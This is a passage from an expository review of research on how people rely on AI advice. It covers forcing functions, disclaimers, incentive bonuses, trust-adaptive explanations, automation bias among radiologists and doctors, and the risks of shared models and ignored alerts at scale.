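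These results are encouraging, but they do not show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. People could also ask for more research without penalty, which makes it easier to refuse wrong verdicts than in an experiment where they must give an answer. They sent 27% of the correct verdicts for more research, and a newsroom would have to pay for that work.

The documents did not name their sources, and some people looked for other signs of reliability, such as statistics. A misleading document full of statistics might have convinced them.

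An explanation can also point to evidence in the question itself. In the quiz tournament, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues examined 57 features of the explanations and found that the best signs of a right answer were coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question. Players were more influenced by quotations and by wording that resembled the question. Citing clues was the only feature that ranked high both as a sign of a right answer and as an influence on players. But the tournament did not assign explanations at random, and a system that cites clues well may also give better answers.

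### Thinking before seeing the answer

Some measures, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, are meant to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Unlike sources and evidence, they give people no new information.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three changes to how an AI's advice was presented. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. In one version, people decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they had to click to see it. Other people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure, or had no AI.

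The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing function and 49% for people with no AI. Forcing functions reduced the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. The three versions of the forcing function did not differ significantly from one another.

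Over all the meals, however, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without them. Both sets of figures can hold only if people did worse with forcing functions when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. Forcing functions raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by only about 5 when it was right, but the AI was right three times as often, so the overall gain was small. By this rough calculation, forcing functions would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right much more than 80% of the time.

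People also rated the forcing versions as more complex. They trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it, but these differences were not significant. Those who trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

In the usual two-step experiments on AI advice, people must give their own answer before they see the AI's. This requirement is itself a forcing function, so the experiments may understate how much people defer when they see the AI's answer first.

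### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three simple ways to make people more careful with a language model. The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic problems from law-school admission tests and asked them to count the beans in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common on the logic problems.

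One group saw a standard disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another saw red highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. A third saw an argument for the answer but had to work out the answer themselves. The table shows what people did on the logic problems when their first answer differed from the AI's.

| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
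|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people reject significantly more wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. If the figures for highlighting are accurate and the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with people, they would lose about 11 right answers and avoid at most four wrong ones. Four is the maximum because the table also counts cases in which people rejected wrong advice but kept a wrong answer of their own.

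Highlighting may have failed because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether the sentence is true. A model may split its probability between "start" and "begin" yet assign a high probability to each word of a false claim or a bad argument. People who saw the highlighting found the advice less accurate and less helpful.

The disclaimer was the only measure that seemed to help people tell right advice from wrong. With plain advice, people were 1.17 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, and the disclaimer raised this to 1.62. That result was barely significant, rests on two logic problems and did not recur in the bean-jar task. None of the three measures significantly improved final accuracy on either task. A disclaimer takes almost no effort to add, but Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing one that appears with every answer.

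Implicit answers took the most time. With the bean jars, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and they spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time their first answer had taken. Many did not bother to use it. Under the loosest definition of reliance, which counts any movement towards the AI's number, people followed good advice 67% of the time, down from 91% with plain advice.

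A more ambitious proposal is for the system to make no recommendation, so that users have nothing to accept by default. Warren and colleagues describe Miller's idea of "evaluative AI", in which the system gives the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. For example, a doctor might see which findings fit pneumonia and which count against it, then the same for heart failure.

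But people also lose the AI's judgement about how to weigh the evidence, which matters most when the AI is better at the task than they are. Palod and colleagues' test of two-sided arguments only partly shows how this would work, because people still saw the AI's answer.

### Practice in finding errors

People might also learn to recognise bad advice by studying examples of it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Most participants practised on eight extra reviews between two sets of ten. They corrected the words the AI had highlighted, decided whether its verdict was right and then learned what they had missed.

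After the practice, people were less willing to follow the AI's right advice and no better at resisting its wrong advice. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

The choice of examples may have contributed. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but only two in ten in the tests, so the practice made it look worse than it was. But people had already underestimated its accuracy before practising, at about six in ten, and their estimate was about the same afterwards.

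Participants may also have been tired, since the session took 51 minutes on average. The changes did not differ significantly between people who practised and a comparison group who worked through the same eight reviews without feedback.

Another problem is that people practised correcting the AI's explanations, which does not necessarily teach them when its verdict will be wrong. The researchers had decided by hand what each highlighted word should indicate, following guidelines on fake reviews, so people were learning where the highlights departed from those guidelines. Practice should work better if the AI's errors follow a pattern that the exercise reveals, but this experiment did not test that.

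### Paying people to decide for themselves

The effort that puts people off checking advice can also put them off working out their own answer, even when they know exactly how good the AI is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this in a formula. A person who wants the best return accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, and P(person) is the chance that the person would be right after working out the answer. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and the effort of working out the answer subtracts λ.

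Suppose a worker earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses 4 pence for a wrong one, and values the effort at 1 penny. The last term is then 1/10, so she accepts the AI's answer even when it is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than her own.

An employer who wants a worker to use her own judgement more can add a bonus, θ, for each right answer she works out herself. She collects the bonus only if she is right, so it offsets her effort on average when θ = λ / P(person), where λ is the value she puts on the effort and P(person) is her chance of being right. If λ is 1 penny and she would be right 80% of the time, the bonus should be 1.25 pence.

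In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for those they chose to work out themselves. A third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| Payment | AI's answer accepted without trying | Final accuracy | Images completed |
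|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of answers people accepted without trying. But many people who got the flat bonus got around it by choosing to solve the image themselves and then submitting the answer the AI had already given. This happened 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. One participant wrote that they would do this even when the AI's recommendation was correct.

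The targeted bonus helped most on images where people usually do better than the AI, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. Where the AI usually does better, people formally accepted its answer less often (52.3% compared with 73.4%), but their accuracy did not fall. The bonus also increased mental load and reduced the number of images people completed.

The paper reports the differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A comparison between groups of 60 people could not normally distinguish a difference that small from chance. The experiment is much better evidence that bonuses change how people use advice than that bonuses improve decisions.

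### Explanations that depend on trust

A measure that raises or lowers reliance on all advice can still be useful if it reaches people who are likely to err in the opposite direction. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by asking people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors chose between diagnoses. On each problem, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, and then learned who had been right.

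Doctors' trust in the AI predicted which mistakes they would make next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers showed people an explanation supporting the AI's answer only when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong only when it was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced how often people rejected right advice by 13–31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong advice by 10–23%. Total reliance errors also fell, so people were not simply exchanging one kind of mistake for the other.

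Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations became less accurate, possibly because they also saw many persuasive arguments for wrong diagnoses.

A 10-second pause before people could make their final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, because it gave people no reason to take the advice seriously.

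The researchers then replaced their simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions.

| Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Using this outside an experiment would be difficult, because it depends on measuring how much the user trusts the system. Asking after every decision would be tiresome, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour; their best estimate correlated only at about 0.5 with the trust people reported. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which is rare in ordinary use.

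High trust is sometimes appropriate. If an AI is much better than its user, counter-explanations could make decisions worse. A company could also use its knowledge of a customer's doubts to persuade them to accept a bad recommendation, a kind of manipulation that Srinivasan and Thomason warn against.

### Which results have been repeated

The best-supported finding is that explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues confirmed this result, which Bansal and colleagues and Marusich and colleagues had already seen on other tasks.

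Forced reflection has some independent support. Making people wait reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment and, when trust was high, on science questions. Paying people for accuracy also reduced over-reliance in several experiments, including Vasconcelos and colleagues' with mazes and Shaw and Nave's with puzzles. These studies were all short, so none shows whether people would tolerate the extra effort for months.

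Support for showing sources comes mainly from one large experiment. The fact-checking study is consistent with it but did not include a group that saw no evidence. Trust-adaptive explanations worked with lay people, doctors and a real language model, but one team ran all the tests, with 20 or 30 people per group. Only one online study supports the targeted bonus.

Bo and colleagues cite a study in a more natural setting, a classroom, where disclaimers reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance from a language model. When Bo and colleagues tested disclaimers with bean jars, they did not find this benefit, which suggests that it depends on the task.

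The quiz tournament is a rare case in which people worked with AI over several rounds, some of them in person, and really wanted to win. Teams kept 98.0% of their right answers after seeing the AI's suggestions, and their accuracy rose from 42.8% on first guesses to 81.7% on final answers. They also got better with experience at choosing between their two AI systems. When the systems disagreed and one was right, the teams' success rate rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

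Despite their experience, teams failed to switch from a wrong first answer 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with it and the other had the right answer.

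## Are professionals better protected than lay users?

Most of the experiments so far used students or online volunteers, who often knew little about the task and had little to lose. Professionals such as radiologists and judges have years of training, work on decisions with serious consequences and have to answer for their mistakes, any of which might make them more careful with an AI's advice. The best evidence on whether they are more careful comes from medicine.

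### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

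| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made hardly any difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists correctly read more than twice as many mammograms as the least experienced, but they still misread more than half.

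The falls may be smaller in a clinic. The radiologists read no mammograms without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reports, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have misjudged on their own. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. But the high error rate could also have made the falls smaller than they would be in a clinic, since radiologists who noticed frequent mistakes may have trusted the AI less than they would trust a tool that is nearly always right.

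Experience also matters less when the AI makes fewer mistakes. The figures in the table imply that when 30% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, very experienced radiologists are right about 71% of the time overall and inexperienced ones about 62%. If only 5% of the suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be 80% and 77%. A hospital might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior staff until the AI was used on a group of patients for whom it was often wrong.

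A simulation with trainee radiologists found a smaller effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees chose the right next step for the patient 84.0% of the time when given a correct risk estimate and 67.3% when given a deliberately wrong one. Wrong estimates clearly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of trainees early in their residency, while advanced trainees' accuracy stayed stable.

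An AI can also mislead radiologists by flagging nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but unlike Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, it compared the same people under both conditions.

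### Heatmaps and a biased model

An explanation might help professionals recognise an unsound diagnosis if they know what a sound one looks like. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. This is the experiment with the pneumonia detector that relied on the patient's age.

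The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows how AI changed it.

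| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the heatmaps, clinicians recovered about 2 of the 11 points they lost to the biased model, but the difference was not significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half of the harm or none of it, but almost certainly not all of it.

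Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To treat a heatmap that highlights the bones as a warning, the clinician has to realise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia and then reject a prediction that may look plausible for an elderly patient. Radiologists might have read the heatmaps more critically than the participants, who were general hospital staff. The participants also saw only three biased cases, so they had little opportunity to notice a pattern.

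Specialists also seem to gain little from heatmaps with an ordinary model. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% after they also saw a heatmap. The last increase was not significant.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it was important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of them trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

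### A bare diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

Written explanations from a language model did better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their own diagnoses instead of picking from options.

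The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
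|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges appear because the researchers counted cases with sound and faulty explanations separately. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from a diagnosis alone.

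Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the list but not the one with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed about the same share of wrong diagnoses with reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Part of the reasoning's advantage over the bare diagnosis must have come from GPT-4 itself, which got one more case in 20 right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

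The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, radiologists still did best with reasoning. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, reasoning had no significant advantage: radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it could easily miss a real benefit. The results are encouraging for written reasoning, but it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the explanation.

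The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so radiologists stop searching for a sixth. Alternatively, GPT-4's wrong first choices may have been mistakes that many radiologists would have made without it. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from four to seven cases per format.

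### Doctors with training in AI

A hospital could also train its staff to question an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. They had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or conventional references. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the cases.

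Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those offered recommendations altered to contain errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14.0 points after adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, the loss there would be about 28 points. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group did so, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

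The trial shows that a course of this kind does not make doctors immune to bad AI advice. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between good and bad advice, not between bad advice and no advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from different developers. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

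That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, though with different doctors and a newer model. The signal gave the doctors information about the particular case, which general training cannot provide. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other language models may detect a planted error more easily than a mistake they would have made themselves.

### Which doctors gain and which lose

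Weaker doctors seem to gain most from AI advice. Cusacovich and colleagues measured the share of simulated consultations in which doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three. With the software, this share rose by 34.8 percentage points among the doctors who did worst without it and fell by 3.0 points among those who did best, though the fall could be due to chance. The software also helped most with the hardest cases, while doctors did slightly worse with it on the easiest ones.

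These differences are probably exaggerated. The researchers ranked the doctors by their results without AI, which came from only 5 to 13 consultations each. A good doctor who happened to do badly in those consultations would count as weak, then appear to improve a great deal with AI.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with real hospital records of rare blood diseases. Its 28 doctors ranged from recent trainees to consultant haematologists. Each made a diagnosis, revised it after seeing ten suggestions from a ChatGPT model, and could revise it again after reading the model's reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved the scores of recent trainees and of senior doctors from other specialties, but not those of haematologists, whose scores were much higher to begin with. Reading the reasoning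 did not significantly improve any group's scores further. The doctors had already changed their answers once by then, which may be why reasoning appeared less useful here than it did to the radiologists.

When the model's ten suggestions did not include the right disease, doctors' answers rarely improved, and showing the model's reasoning did not change this. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model misled doctors. However, they counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, so a doctor who sensibly ignored a useless list would count as a failure. The study also had no group that took a second look without AI, and each level of experience had only seven doctors.

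The people with the most to gain are often also the most exposed to errors, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) observes of junior doctors. Restricting the tool to senior staff would therefore avoid some harm but withhold it from those it helps most. A professional qualification is not a reliable basis for deciding who should have it either. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were somewhat more accurate than students, but the difference was not significant.

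### Rejecting good advice

Experienced people can also reject advice that is better than their own judgement. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%.

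Under-reliance is one explanation. The researchers suggest that doctors may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They also suggest that some doctors asked GPT-4 poor questions and so may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The trial tested neither explanation. Telling the doctors to defer more often would help with the first problem but not the second.

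The radiology experiment is clearer, because everyone with AI help saw GPT-4's diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who read its reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists followed about 92% of these correct diagnoses. By a rough calculation, rejecting the rest lowered their accuracy by about 6 percentage points. To match GPT-4, they would have had to solve about a third of the cases it got wrong. They rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they still had to find the right ones, which is harder.

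The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram study also under-relied on suggestions, although people usually cite the study as a warning about over-reliance. They gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms for which they had a correct suggestion. By the calculation above, the inexperienced group was right about 62% of the time, while someone who copied every suggestion in the main test would have been right 70% of the time.

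This does not mean that hospitals should let the models decide. In a written case, someone has already chosen the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient can notice things that never reach the model. But researchers who count only the wrong advice that doctors accept will miss the patients who would have been better off if their doctor had followed the model's advice.

### Stakes and responsibility

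In most of these experiments, nobody's health depended on the doctors' decisions, so the doctors may have taken less care than they would at work. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews took place in ordinary practice. Almost 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with AI.

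This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any simulation, but it measured the whole screening procedure, not how radiologists responded to wrong advice. The radiologists could have missed more of the cancers the AI overlooked, as the ten British readers did, and still have found more cancers overall.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias, though his experiment did not test this. Legal responsibility also gives doctors reasons both to follow and to reject recommendations. As Sánchez explains, a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. A doctor worried about both risks may document decisions more carefully without making better ones.

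Doctors defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Part of the problem may therefore be how professionals take advice from any source they regard as competent.

### Law and finance

Judges, lawyers, loan officers and financial advisers may respond differently from these clinicians, so the medical figures should not be applied to them directly. In their savings-bank study, Yang and colleagues found that customers followed investment advice more often when a human banker had the final say. But this finding is about customers' reactions, and a banker who reassures customers may not be good at catching the AI's mistakes.

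How well professionals are protected probably depends largely on what they can check. If an AI cites a court ruling, a lawyer can look it up in a few minutes. But a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend, nor can a lender look up whether a borrower will default.

Professionals may not discover an AI's mistakes through experience. A lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether the applicants she refused would have done so. If an AI wrongly labels a group of reliable borrowers as risky and she always follows it, she will never see evidence of the error, so even with 20 years of experience she could be no better at spotting it than a new lender.

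Autism diagnosis depends on judging behaviour instead of reading a scan. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Their confidence did not track whether the AI was right.

### What expertise protects against

Doctors can fail to learn from contrary evidence even when they see the outcome of every decision. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, and showed them after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

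The doctors gave the drug to 89% of patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Following the labels meant treating about ten fewer of the 30 "low" patients, which would mean around five fewer recoveries. The doctors' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they used the drug.

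Members of the public made the same mistake in an earlier version of the task. That version did not present the labels as coming from an AI, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. But the result suggests that doctors are not much better than other people at testing an AI's claims against experience when their medical knowledge does not help.

Because the disease was invented, participants could not use the kind of knowledge that helped in other experiments. Experienced radiologists could compare a suggested rating with the mammogram, and expert bird identifiers could see that an AI's photographs showed another species. Expertise protects best against advice that conflicts with something the expert can see or already knows. Experts who rely on AI for long enough may lose some of that skill.

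Professional expertise offers less protection against AI faults visible only across many cases than against errors in a single case. A doctor can check whether an X-ray shows signs of pneumonia. To find out that a model predicts pneumonia in most patients over 80, she would need its record on many patients, which medical training does not provide.

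## What changes when AI advice is used at scale?

When millions of people use the same AI, a single update can suddenly change how often it is wrong, but their habits of checking its advice change much more slowly.

In an invented example, an AI makes one million recommendations a day. At first it is 95% accurate, and its users catch 40% of its errors. The developer then raises its accuracy to 99%. Because users now rarely see a mistake, they become less careful and catch only 15% of errors. Later, a faulty update lowers accuracy to 95% again, and no one notices at first.

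| Stage | Accuracy | Wrong recommendations a day | Caught by users | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 95% | 50,000 | 40% | 30,000 |
| Improvement | 99% | 10,000 | 15% | 8,500 |
| Faulty update | 95% | 50,000 | 15% | 42,500 |

The improvement is worth having even though people check less. If they stopped checking altogether, 10,000 errors a day would get through, a third of the number at launch. But after the faulty update, 12,500 more errors get through each day than at launch, even though the AI is as accurate as it was then, because people still treat it as if it were right 99% of the time.

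Over a long enough period, the better system probably still lets through fewer errors in total. When it works properly, it lets through 21,500 fewer errors a day than at launch, so 100 such days would outweigh up to 172 days of the faulty update. The lower total is not very reassuring, though, if the extra errors all concern one drug or one group of borrowers.

If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, an individual user would struggle to notice. Someone who gets 20 recommendations a day and catches 15% of the errors would find about one a month before the update and one a week after it, and could easily mistake the increase for bad luck. A developer who checked a random sample of 1,000 recommendations would find about 50 errors instead of 10 on the first day.

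### Watching for rare errors

The drop from 40% to 15% is made up, but people do get worse at catching errors as the errors get rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Experts can also miss problems when a usually reliable machine fails. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that warned them of possible collisions several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the simulation, far fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

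Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why this is hard to avoid in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Having operators keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

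Even an attentive operator must judge whether the machine is doing its job well, although the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

"Ironies of Automation" describes a half-hour limit on watching a dial, which does not carry over directly to reading an AI's advice. Its point about judging a superior machine does carry over, as does its warning that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. The paper argues that machines should fail obviously, but a language model's wrong answers usually read as well as its right ones.

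Bainbridge also saw that requiring explanations people can use can limit how well a computer makes decisions. If operators have to check its decisions in detail, it must use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even where another method would work better.

### One mistake, many people

Which users receive the wrong recommendations can matter a great deal in practice, although it made no difference in the invented example. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 5% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five refuse the same reliable borrower is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five follow the same model, the chance is one in 20. Each lender makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with a shared model all five refuse the same people, who then have nowhere else to apply.

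Real lenders lie somewhere in between, since they have always looked at much the same credit records. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that employers can make worse choices overall when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own method.

A shared error is also harder to notice. A junior doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis might ask a colleague, who agrees because he got the same answer from the same AI. The people pricing used cars in Mishra and colleagues' experiment similarly mistook two matching verdicts from one model for confirmation. Consulting a different AI is only a partial check. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

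The developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once, but only after somebody reports it. Most users never find out which advice was wrong. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, when people didn't get that feedback, an assistant's track record made no clear difference to whether they followed its advice.

### Warnings that doctors ignore

People can also start to ignore advice because too much of it is useless. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors when a drug could harm a patient, for example by interacting with another drug. Most of this software follows fixed rules instead of learning from data, but it has given automated advice to large numbers of professionals for decades.

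Doctors dismiss most computerized alerts about the orders they enter. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that they overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. At the hospital described in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors could override an alert only after getting a password from a pharmacist, who explained in detail why the drug combination was risky. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts.

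Many overrides are sensible, so a high override rate is not always a sign of neglect. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given in 33% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. In another 27.1%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If those answers were sincere, the software recorded these alerts as overridden even though the doctors had taken the advice.

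The alerts can be poor. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pair of blood thinners triggered half of the alerts. The software also did not use patient data, such as ECG results, that would have shown some warnings to be unnecessary.

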